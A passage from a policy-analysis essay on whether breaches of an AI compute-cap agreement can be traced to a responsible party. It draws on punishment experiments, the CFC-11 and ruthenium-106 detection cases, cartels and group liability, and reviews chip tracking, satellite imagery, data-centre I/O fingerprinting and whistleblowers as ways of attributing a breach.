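One version of the experiment had no punishment. In two others, players decided after seeing the results whether to punish individuals or the whole group. In the last two, they decided before anyone contributed, and the punishment was automatic. In the collective version of this commitment, each player voted on whether everyone should lose 20 tokens if anybody failed to contribute. The software applied one randomly chosen player's vote and showed the group whether the threat was in force.

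The results for the last ten rounds were:

| Rule | Share of players contributing | Average earnings in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 34% | 36.8 |
| Individual, decided afterwards | 29% | 33.5 |
| Collective, decided afterwards | 30% | 33.7 |
| Individual, decided in advance | 50% | 35.1 |
| Collective, decided in advance | 62–66% | 40.0–41.5 |

The ranges reflect slightly different figures in the paper's two analyses. Collective punishment alone had almost no effect. It needed an advance commitment, because a selfish player has no reason to pay for punishment once the round is over.

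Groups that vote for punishment may already be more cooperative, but because one randomly chosen vote decided whether the threat applied, groups with the same number of votes in favour can be compared with and without it. Among groups in which two of the four members voted for collective punishment, 76% of players contributed with the threat in force and 43% without it. With three votes in favour, the figures were 92% and 56%. With only one, the difference in contributions was small and statistically uncertain, and average earnings were lower with the threat (33.8 tokens) than without it (37.8). Imposing a collective penalty on an unwilling group may therefore do more harm than good. Duell and colleagues also cite a 1997 experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter in which the experimenters imposed such a penalty and contributions declined over time.

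The low accuracy of the individual reports explains much of the advantage of collective punishment. A player gained 10 tokens by keeping the 20 instead of contributing them. A partner who had committed to punishing reported non-contributors took 15 tokens from anyone so reported. But contributors were reported 40% of the time and non-contributors 60%, so keeping the tokens raised a player's expected loss by only 3 per partner. Three such partners raised it by 9, still less than the 10 gained, and they cost an honest contributor an average of 18 tokens per round. Punishing individuals also worked when Duell and colleagues ran versions with more accurate reports.

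Collective punishment also benefited from a total that was always accurate, which ruled out false alarms. If the total had wrongly shown a missing contribution in one round in twenty, each member of a fully cooperative group would have lost an average of 1 token per round, a small loss compared with the 20 tokens that full cooperation adds to each player's earnings. The larger risk is that players would mistake a false alarm for cheating and stop contributing, which this experiment could not test.

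### Detecting lies without identifying liars

Several recent experiments use the Mind Game, in which participants think of a number or write one down in private, see a random number on a screen, and receive money if they say the two match. Nobody can tell whether a particular participant has lied, but the experimenters know how many matches to expect by chance. If one in ten should match and 300 out of 1,000 participants claim a match, about 200 have lied.

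Schild, in *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* (2026), reports that the threat of collective punishment reduced lying by roughly 40% across four experiments. Studies of individual punishment have found similar reductions. The four experiments are part of *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, a set of six preregistered studies with 11,020 participants in three countries. These four are the strongest laboratory evidence that people respond to a group penalty when individual wrongdoers cannot be identified.

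*The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment* (Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2026) found that collective punishment reduced lying, but that stating a limit without a penalty reduced it more, so the penalty itself may not have caused the improvement. The study assigned 1,556 online participants to one of three versions of the Mind Game. The first had no punishment. The second reduced everyone's earnings if lying in the group exceeded a threshold, though by too little to cancel what an individual gained from lying. The third told participants that lying should stay below the same threshold but imposed no penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a penalty can lead people to weigh costs and benefits when they might otherwise have followed the norm.

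This finding might not apply to a larger penalty, and governments may care less than online participants about what strangers consider acceptable. But it makes any experiment that introduces a limit and a penalty together harder to interpret, because the limit alone may cause some of the improvement.

### What student groups can show about states

Experiments can reveal errors that models of rational players leave out. People punish on poor evidence and often abandon an efficient agreement because they don't trust their partners. There is no obvious reason why government officials would avoid either mistake. Experiments can also change the penalty while holding everything else constant, which no historical case allows.

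The experiments are much less informative about how large these effects would be among states. Participants in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment earned an average of €13.67, and those in Chapkovski's earned $22. None of them risked losing a war or an industry, and no single breach could end the game for everybody. A government would also have advisers, intelligence agencies and months to consider its response, so it might punish less impulsively than a student deciding in a few seconds with little money at stake. But it would also have to answer to domestic critics, who might demand punishment before the evidence justified it.

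The coffee mill managers behaved differently enough from the students that any simple extrapolation is doubtful. Their greater caution may have come from professional experience, but each unit was also worth ten times as much to them. Alpízar and colleagues suggest that they may have disliked risk more.

Enforcement in the laboratory also differs greatly from enforcement between states. In Duell and colleagues' most successful version, software carried out the threat and no player could block it. States could write an automatic suspension into an AI agreement, but each would still decide whether to obey it. The experiment shows that a credible commitment helps, but not how states could make one.

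The effect of group size remains largely untested. Alpízar, Chapkovski, Grechenig, Duell and their colleagues all used groups of two to four. Sugaya and Wolitzky call for an experimental test of their prediction that targeted sanctions do better than collective ones in large groups, even when information is scarce. A test could compare groups of 5, 20 and 80 players under the same limited monitoring budget. In some groups, the experimenters would fine only players who fail a random audit. In others, they would fine every player when the group's total is too low.

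## Historical cases: breaches seen before the culprit was known, and groups punished together

Scientists who monitor the ozone layer have faced a problem like the one in the ten-state example, where an independent estimate exceeds what the parties declare and nobody knows whose declaration is false. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out world production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010 because they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Manufacturers had used one of them, CFC-11, mainly to make insulating foam. The parties report their production, and monitoring stations measure how much CFC-11 is in the air.

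### Detecting the CFC-11 breach

After 2010, CFC-11 should have escaped only from old foam and equipment, in smaller amounts each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*) found that its concentration in the air fell only about half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, to 67,000, although the parties had reported almost no production since 2006.

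CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, and unusual air circulation can slow its removal, which can make emissions appear to rise when they have not. Montzka and colleagues' simulations suggested that circulation could explain as much as half of the apparent rise, but not all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%. Most emissions come from the north, and the simulations could reproduce the wider difference only if emissions had increased.

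Old foam was an unlikely source of the CFC-11. To explain the measurements, the share of its gas that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years. If the gas came from foam in demolished buildings, emissions should also have risen first in rich countries, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

Detection was slow. Emissions began to rise in 2013, and scientists were discussing the odd measurements at conferences in 2016, but the paper appeared only in May 2018.

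It also left the culprit unknown. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and winds spread it around the world, so a remote station would record much the same slowdown whichever country was responsible. In Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Scientists Discover Source of New CFC emissions*, Ron Prinn, one of the leaders of a global monitoring network, explains that scientists chose remote sites because they wanted air representative of the whole atmosphere.

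The measurements contained one clue that the emissions came from eastern Asia, but they didn't identify the country. In autumn, winds carry pollution from Eurasia to the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities.

### How scientists traced the gas

To narrow down the source, scientists needed stations close enough to industry to detect its pollution before it mixed with the rest of the air. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both recorded short spikes in CFC-11 when air arrived from industrial areas, and the spikes had grown since 2012. Teams in Britain, Switzerland and the United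 States used weather data to work out where the air had been, then estimated which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the measurements.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this works. Regions A and B each emit 5 units. On some days, the air reaching a station carries 80% of A's contribution and 20% of B's, and on others the shares are reversed. The station records 5 on both kinds of day. If A's emissions double, it records 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 on the first kind of day and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 on the second. Only one pair of emissions, 10 from A and 5 from B, fits both readings. If the wind always mixed the two regions equally, the station would record 7.5 every day, and any pair of emissions totaling 15 would fit. Changing winds therefore meet the theory's condition of pairwise identifiability, because extra emissions from A and from B alter the record in different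 ways.

*Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (Science News, 2019) reports that eastern China emitted about 6,400 tonnes of the chemical a year in 2008–2012 and 13,400 in 2014–2017, with most of the increase in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase of 7,000 tonnes a year was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, which the scientists estimated at 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in any other region the stations could observe.

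The monitoring stations did not cover most of the world. The two in Asia could detect emissions from the Korean peninsula, western Japan and a part of China with about 35% of its population. Others covered parts of North America, Europe and southern Australia. Three of the scientists write in the University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

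The size of the unexplained remainder is uncertain. The estimate for eastern China has a standard error of 3,000 tonnes, so the true increase could easily have been 4,000 or 10,000 tonnes. Some of the remainder may be measurement error, and some may have come from parts of China that the stations could not observe.

### What made the emissions fall

By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, slightly below their level before the rise. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and also returned to roughly their earlier level.

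The timing suggests that detection alone may have been enough. In August 2018, nine months before Rigby and colleagues published, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Britain promised a continued crackdown on illegal production and use, according to Science News. China carried out inspections later that year and in 2019. Emissions also seem to have fallen in places nobody had identified, because eastern China accounted for only about 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points.

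But China was already under suspicion in 2018, partly because of the clue from Hawaii. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that the campaign group investigated in China immediately after the first paper and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among foam makers. The *New York Times* also reported illegal production and use. The Chinese government therefore had strong reasons to investigate its own foam industry before atmospheric scientists could show how much of the gas came from there.

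Some of the decline in production may have come before the first paper. In eastern China, emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 were unusually high after 2013 and declined one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already falling in 2017–2018. Chinese inspectors also found much less illegal production than the atmospheric data implied. They may have missed large producers, or those producers may have closed before the inspectors arrived.

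The evidence suggests that China did not need a formal finding against it to act, but it does not show that a signal would have been enough without identifying the source. The unexplained fall in emissions outside China is the best evidence that detection alone can work. But that fall may have happened because foam makers in other countries had been using Chinese CFC-11 and lost their supply.

No party suspended the Montreal Protocol over the CFC-11 breach. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, the parties held their 38th meeting in November 2026 and agreed on $695 million for the fund that helps developing countries comply. Suspending the treaty would have made little sense, because most countries had switched to other chemicals and going back to CFCs would have damaged the ozone layer they wanted to protect.

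The case was also easier than a breach of an AI limit would be. The illegal gas saved some foam makers money, but it gave China no strategic advantage that would have forced others to follow. The Chinese government could close private factories without admitting that it had broken the treaty itself. The parties also had time to wait. New foam may have trapped between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-11, which will leak out over decades, but scientists expect limited damage to the ozone layer if production has stopped for good.

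### The monitoring network since 2018

The parties were poor at attributing emissions, so they planned a better network. Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero (2026), in *Expanding the Watch*, trace a series of decisions that began in 2021 with a study of gaps and costs, moved on to mapping possible sites, and by 2024 covered site evaluation and support for pilot projects. In *Decision XXXVII/1* (2025), the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol set aside $100,000 for further work on possible sites and made each country's participation voluntary.

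The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) lists ten locations that would fill the main gaps in monitoring, five of them in priority regions. An advisory committee consulted Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Viet Nam, but by mid-2026 only Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had said they wanted to continue the discussions. In June, the treaty's fund made money available for pilot projects. A new site would start with twice-weekly air samples for about six months and might get continuous instruments after six to 24 months of data collection.

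In November 2026, more than eight years after scientists detected the CFC-11 breach, the parties were still negotiating over additional stations that might help attribute future breaches. They adopted no decision because they could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries.

Scientists have made some progress outside these negotiations. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses two sites in China's Zhejiang province that are more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from eastern China. But a country that wants to hide emissions has little reason to host a station. Gosan and Hateruma were so valuable because they were downwind of China and outside its control.

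The parties already face another discrepancy, over HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce mainly as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Dulguerov and colleagues report that atmospheric measurements imply world emissions of about 14,200 tonnes in 2023, while known sources and reported destruction of the gas imply only 1,600 to 3,700. In November 2026, the parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis.

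Even measurements from a nearby station may not show who is responsible. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* covers another gas that the Protocol controls, and its best estimate is that eastern China accounted for about a third of the global increase from 2017 to 2020. But the uncertainty is so large that the region could have caused all of the increase or none.

### Ruthenium-106: a suspect that denied everything

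In 2017, scientists traced a release much faster, but Russia, the suspected state, never accepted their conclusion. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. The amounts were too small to endanger people far from the source, but France's nuclear safety institute estimated that the source had released 100 to 300 terabecquerels, enough to justify evacuating people within several kilometres. It placed the most likely source between the Volga and the Urals.

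Suspicion fell on Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. It belongs to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, which denied any link. In November, the Russian weather service confirmed that two stations within 100 kilometres of the plant had recorded sharp rises in radioactivity. Russian authorities said the data did not establish the source.

Several kinds of evidence implicated Mayak. Wind patterns pointed to the region. The ratio of two forms of ruthenium indicated that the fuel had left its reactor unusually recently. Mayak had a contract to make cerium-144 for a physics experiment in Europe, which required recently removed fuel, and it was the only plant able to do the job. It cancelled the contract that December. A 2020 study found that the ruthenium came from a type of Russian-designed reactor, and a shipment of fuel from such reactors had reached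 Mayak about six weeks before the release.

None of this produced an agreed finding. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences set up an international committee. Its foreign members accepted the French conclusion, but its Russian members cited an official inspection that had found nothing wrong at Mayak, and they suggested that unusual weather had carried the ruthenium from elsewhere.

The release was probably an accident rather than a deliberate breach, so it doesn't test deterrence. But it shows that evidence can convince most outside experts without convincing the suspect, or at least without making it confess. A treaty body that needed the suspect's agreement could not have acted. Ownership may partly explain the contrast with CFC-11. China could blame private companies, whereas blaming Mayak would have meant blaming a state company in a closed city. A government that ran a secret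 AI project itself would be in Russia's position.

### Railway price wars and maple syrup

Cartels have punished everyone, which did not happen in either environmental case. In the 1880s, the Joint Executive Committee coordinated the railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The railways could not enforce their agreement in court. The committee gave each railway a share of the traffic and collected weekly figures on what they carried, but each railway set its own rates and could offer secret discounts.

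Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways switched between cooperation and price wars, as they would in the Green–Porter model. Because weak demand can also lower prices, Porter estimated demand and supply together. He accounted for when the Great Lakes were free of ice, since ships then competed with the railways for freight. He rejected the explanation that changes in demand and costs alone produced the data, in favour of switches in the railways' behaviour. Under otherwise similar conditions, the railways charged about two thirds more and carried about a third less freight when they cooperated.

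This is good evidence that the price wars happened, but weaker evidence about why they started. New railways entering the market or disputes over market share could also have caused them. Ellison (1994) reanalysed the same data in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* and found some support for the Green–Porter explanation. He also considered whether some railways had actually cut their prices in secret, which never happens in the pure model.

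A railway that carried far more than its share in the weekly figures was an obvious suspect, although shippers might have had innocent reasons for choosing it. But the other railways, like the firms in Green and Porter's model, could not aim a price war at that railway alone, so better attribution would have helped them little.

Quebec's maple syrup federation has more than 7,000 members, who account for over 90% of Canadian production, and it can punish them individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that producers who break its rules can lose their syrup, have their sugar shacks searched, and face fines, legal action and eventually the loss of their farms. They suggest that individual producers fear these penalties rather than a general price war.

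The comparison fits their theory that large groups need individual monitoring and targeted punishment, but it does not isolate the effect of size, because the federation has government backing, which the railways lacked. A small cartel with the same legal powers might also have preferred fines to price wars. The 7,000 producers could hardly have kept to their quotas by watching each other, so the federation had to build a system that checks individual sales.

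### How group liability can expose the culprit

A defender of collective punishment can argue that outsiders do not need to identify a violator if its own group can. The threat of punishing the whole group gives its members a reason to find and stop the violator.

Medieval courts enforced debts between towns by holding a debtor's fellow merchants responsible, as Greif explains in *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (2006). If a merchant from town B bought cloth on credit in town A and went home without paying, A's court had no power over him there, so it asked B's court to make him pay. If B's court refused, A's court could seize the goods of any merchant from B who was in A. B's other merchants therefore wanted their court to judge the debtor fairly, even though he was one of their own. The seller could give credit without knowing whether the buyer was honest, as long as he knew which town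 the buyer came from.

If someone from B owes a debt of 10 in A, where B's merchants keep goods worth 200, those merchants stand to lose far more than 10 by protecting the debtor. Their court can take the money from him, so they can avoid the collective penalty at his expense. If the system works well, A rarely has to punish anybody for another person's debt.

The system sometimes worked badly because the two courts could disagree in good faith about whether the buyer had paid. A might then seize goods, B might retaliate, and trade could stop for a time, much as a false alarm can start a price war. Greif argues that the system declined in the late 13th century partly because trade grew. As towns grew, their merchants knew less about each other, and it became easier to lie about one's home town. England limited the practice by law in 1275.

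*Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin, 1996) applies a related idea to ethnic groups. In its model, people meet at random and can cooperate with or cheat each other. They know the past conduct of members of their own group, but cannot tell members of the other group apart. Someone cheated by a member of the other group therefore knows that the offence happened but cannot identify the offender, while the offender's own group can.

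The model has two kinds of peaceful equilibrium. In what Fearon and Laitin call a spiral equilibrium, people behave well because they expect any dispute between individuals to spread to both groups. With in-group policing, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's group to identify and punish him. Accidents do much less harm under in-group policing, since only one person is punished and the two groups continue to cooperate.

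The two arguments support collective punishment to different degrees. In Greif's account, threatening the group directly causes its court to act. Fearon and Laitin show that policing can keep the peace even when the other group does not retaliate. Fear of a spiral may give leaders a reason to organise such policing, but showing that the spiral and policing are both equilibria does not prove that one leads to the other.

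### When members can see and restrain each other

Some lenders now make small loans to groups whose members are jointly responsible for each other's debts, hoping that neighbours will know who can't pay and who won't. Karlan (2007), in *Social Connections and Group Banking*, studied borrowers in Peru whose groups had formed almost at random. Those who lived closer to their fellow members or shared their culture repaid more reliably. Members also seemed to know which defaulters deserved punishment.

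That shows that neighbours can monitor each other, but not that group liability makes them do it. Giné and Karlan (2014) tested this in *Group versus Individual Liability*, with a bank in the Philippines. The bank removed joint liability from randomly chosen existing groups, which continued to meet regularly. Defaults did not increase over the next three years. The meetings, or the borrowers' wish to get another loan, may have been enough to keep them repaying without any threat to the innocent. Chapkovski's student groups also contributed no more under collective sanctions than under individual ones, even when players could punish each other.

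Members who know the culprit must also benefit from exposing it. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of detecting a breach, and each member loses 1 if they do. If the penalty applies even when the group hands over the violator, reporting the breach raises a member's expected loss from 0.5 to 1, so it does better to help hide the breach. If identifying the violator cancels the penalty for everyone else, reporting saves each innocent member 0.5 on average. Such a rule needs some check on the evidence, because a group could otherwise escape punishment by blaming its weakest member.

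Even then, each member may wait for someone else to report the breach, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If members expect others to act, adding witnesses can make exposure less likely. Suppose an informer loses 0.1 to retaliation, while a report spares each member a loss of 0.5. If two members know about the breach and decide independently, each stays silent 20% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and both stay silent 4% of the time. If nine members know, each stays silent 82% of the time, and nobody reports the breach 16% of the time.

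Finally, members need some power over the violator. China's crackdown on CFC-11 comes closest to what defenders of group liability have in mind. The Chinese government could inspect Shandong's foam factories when other countries could not, and suspicion of the whole country gave it a reason to. A government has similar powers over its own AI companies, which is why some treaty proposals make it responsible for them.

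Governments have much less power over each other. Under a compute cap, close allies might share intelligence, and a country that supplies chips might notice suspicious orders and stop deliveries. Making those countries share the penalty could encourage them to act. But if China or the United States ran a secret project, Brazil would probably neither know about it nor be able to stop it, even if the threat of shared punishment gave it a reason to try.

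## Technical evidence: what each kind of AI monitoring reveals about who breached a limit

In the CFC-11 case, air measurements traced the emissions to a region of China, but people on the ground had to find the factories. If a compute cap were breached, investigators might trace the breach to any of five levels: the chips that ran the prohibited training, the site that housed them, the company that operated them, the customer that was renting them, or the state responsible. Only the state is a party to the agreement, so identifying the others matters mainly as a step towards identifying the state.

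The company using a data centre or its chips may not own them. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Oracle as the owner of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. If one of them broke the cap on American-owned chips in a Malaysian data centre, the governments of Malaysia, the United States and China could each argue that another was responsible.

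Whether monitoring identifies who breached a limit depends largely on what the monitors were checking. Baker and colleagues divide verification into several tasks: checking that operators describe their declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. All but the last start from a known operator, so any discrepancy already has a suspect. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation, and inspectors would always know who refused. Breaches without a suspect would therefore come mostly from the search for hidden computing power.

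### Counting chips

According to Epoch AI data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) can be traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are known only to have Chinese owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

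It is much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, identified facilities housed only 15% of the chips. Researchers have since found many more sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The newer figures measure computing power rather than numbers of chips, so they are not directly comparable with the 15%.

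If members declared a million fewer chips than the world had produced, the shortfall would not show who had the missing chips. They could be in any member state, in a country outside the agreement or with smugglers. They could also be in a warehouse, since it can take weeks or months to install chips after delivery. The shortfall would also show only that somebody could be training in secret, not that anyone was.

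A register of individual chips would be far more informative than a total. If every chip had a record from the factory to the data centre, inspectors would know which company last had any chip they could not find. This is realistic because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow. The last registered holder might have been robbed, or might have sold the chip to someone who lied about its destination. But it would have to explain what happened, and its answer would give investigators a lead.

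The register would still not show who was using the chip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and most of them rent much of it out. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's estimates of use are much rougher than its estimates of ownership. Its estimate of Google DeepMind's use at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. That range is too wide to reveal a secret project using 100,000 H100s.

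Cloud companies' customer records could close this gap if governments made the companies share them and customers gave their real names. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, but only two require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are.

### Satellite images and electricity records

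A satellite that detects a hidden data centre also shows where it is, so monitors know at once which state hosts it. Atmospheric scientists, by contrast, had to use wind patterns to work out where CFC-11 emissions came from.

Satellite surveillance can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Large data centres need cooling equipment that few other buildings of their size have, while smaller ones look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of an automated classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state that tried seriously might hide 10,000 H100s or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

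The 10-megawatt limit matters more when the cap is lower. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same chips would take about eight years to reach. To break that higher cap in a reasonable time, a violator would need far more chips, probably at sites large enough for satellites to find. The lower cap forbids many projects that satellites would miss. Lowering the cap therefore makes it more likely that a breach will be anonymous or go undetected.

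Finding a data centre does not reveal who uses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that images show buildings, substations and cooling equipment but not the chips inside, and reveal little about what happens once construction ends. A data centre used to train a prohibited model can look the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI sometimes cannot identify the user even at sites it has studied closely, because rental agreements are often secret.

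Other documents can supply part of the answer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia whose chips belong to Huawei and have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Its estimates rely on company disclosures as well as satellite images. This is weak evidence that secret sites could be identified the same way, because Epoch AI finds most data centres through company announcements, news reports and similar sources, and a violator would try not to leave any. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

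Images are most useful where the owner is already known and the limit concerns something visible. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By April 2025, aerial photographs had shown 35. Everyone knew whose data centre it was, so counting the turbines was enough to detect the breach and attribute it. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. A cap on the number of large data centres would be similarly easy to enforce, but a cap on training would not, because aerial images can't show how many FLOP a training run uses.

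Electricity records can also help inspectors locate a data centre. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, and its utility knows who pays the bill. But the records would produce many false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines use electricity in much the same way, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. Satellite images could rule out many of the false leads. The bigger problem is that inspectors need the utility's help, and a government hiding a project can refuse access to the records.

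### Training spread over many sites

Developers can split a training run among several data centres that exchange results over a network. Finding one site then identifies its host state and perhaps its owner, but not necessarily the organisation behind the whole operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a network of small sites, each below the size that members must register. If inspectors found one, its holder could deny doing anything prohibited, and the site might be legal on its own.

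Detection can therefore be much easier than attribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret network has 50 sites and inspectors have an independent 5% chance of finding each one. They have a 92% chance of finding at least one site. But if they need to find five to recognise a common supplier or source of money, their chance of tracing the organiser this way is only about 10%. A lucky find at one site, such as a document or a cooperative technician, could still expose the whole network.

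MIRI is more optimistic, expecting a combination of chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections to connect the sites. It has also made such networks harder to build by changing its draft agreement, which now also limits how much memory an unregistered group of chips may have. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale training run and requires five times as many sites. Each additional site adds another chance of discovery, along with more purchases and people that could lead investigators to the organiser.

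A network that crosses borders is harder to attribute to a state. If investigators found sites in three countries, each government could truthfully say that most of the training took place elsewhere. All three host states might be innocent, and a fourth state might have paid for everything. The members could hold each host responsible for whatever happens on its territory, but this might punish governments whose only failing was weak policing.

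### Telling faults from cheating in monitored data centres

The members already know who operates a monitored data centre, but they may not know whether an anomaly there is a breach.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would monitor every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device turns the passing data into hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data produce the same hashes and that the declared work would have generated the data, so the operator cannot substitute more innocent data and the inspectors never see its trade secrets.

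The system would tie any mismatch to one data centre, and the operator's records might then show which customer was responsible. It is meant to prevent the operator from secretly sending the results of a hidden training run out over the monitored cables, but it doesn't directly stop the run itself. It also does nothing about data centres that the inspectors don't know exist.

A mismatch could result from cheating, a memory error or a bug in the checking software. There can also be innocent mismatches because AI calculations do not always give exactly the same result when repeated. If the members treated every mismatch as a breach, false alarms would soon wreck the agreement, but if they accepted every technical excuse, operators could cheat and blame the equipment. As in the deterrence model's example with a single attacker, the members know who would be responsible for a breach but not whether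 one occurred.

Repeated checks can help distinguish cheating from faults. Suppose faults cause an average of ten mismatches a day at one data centre, and cheating would add another five. An honest operator would still have 15 or more mismatches on about 8% of days, so one bad day proves little. Over 30 days, though, an honest operator would average about 300 mismatches and a cheating one about 450, a difference far too large to be chance.

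This only works if the members have measured the normal fault rate in advance. The rate could also change for innocent reasons, such as a software update. If mismatches increased at every data centre after the update, the software would be the likely cause. An increase at only one would put more pressure on its operator to explain, but a batch of defective equipment there could still be the cause, so inspectors would need to examine the hardware before accusing anyone.

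Another method is to account for how a data centre used its chips. Scher and Thiergart explain that the operator would have to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days and inspectors verify 95% of that time. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the ceiling in the MIRI draft, so this data centre could not have exceeded the ceiling by itself in that month.

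The method gives less assurance about a group of data centres. Ten of them with the same unverified share could together have performed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the ceiling. If other evidence showed that somebody had trained a prohibited model, all ten operators would be suspects even though inspectors had monitored every one. More thorough checks would reduce this problem, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it is hard to tell what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use, especially if a determined state is trying to mislead the inspectors.

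### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Someone who works on a secret project usually knows which organisation runs it, and often which government is paying. A whistleblower can therefore identify the user and the responsible state, which satellites and chip counts can't do. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider the first two relatively simple to set up, but none of the three has been proven to work against a state that wants to hide something.

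The chance that somebody reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. With 20 people, it is about 10%. MIRI relies on this effect when it argues that nobody could keep a network of tens of thousands of sites secret, because technicians would have to visit each one. The calculation overstates the chance of a report from a military program that selects its staff for loyalty and punishes anyone who speaks out.

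Intelligence agencies might identify a violator and still be unable to convince anyone else. To prove that it had intercepted a message, a government might have to reveal how it did so, and the target would then close that channel. Baker and colleagues list as a weakness of national intelligence that third parties have difficulty verifying it. The other members would have to trust an accusation from a government that might benefit if a competitor were punished.

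Signals that identify a party call for caution, because they can make an accusation more persuasive than the evidence justifies. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, the American government confidently accused Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction, and it was wrong.

A tip is more useful when it includes a location. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sensors that detect vibrations, noise or electromagnetic emissions as tools for confirming a suspicion, since someone has to place them near the suspected facility. An inspection after a tip could give the other members evidence they can examine for themselves, without exposing the source.

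### A model of unknown origin

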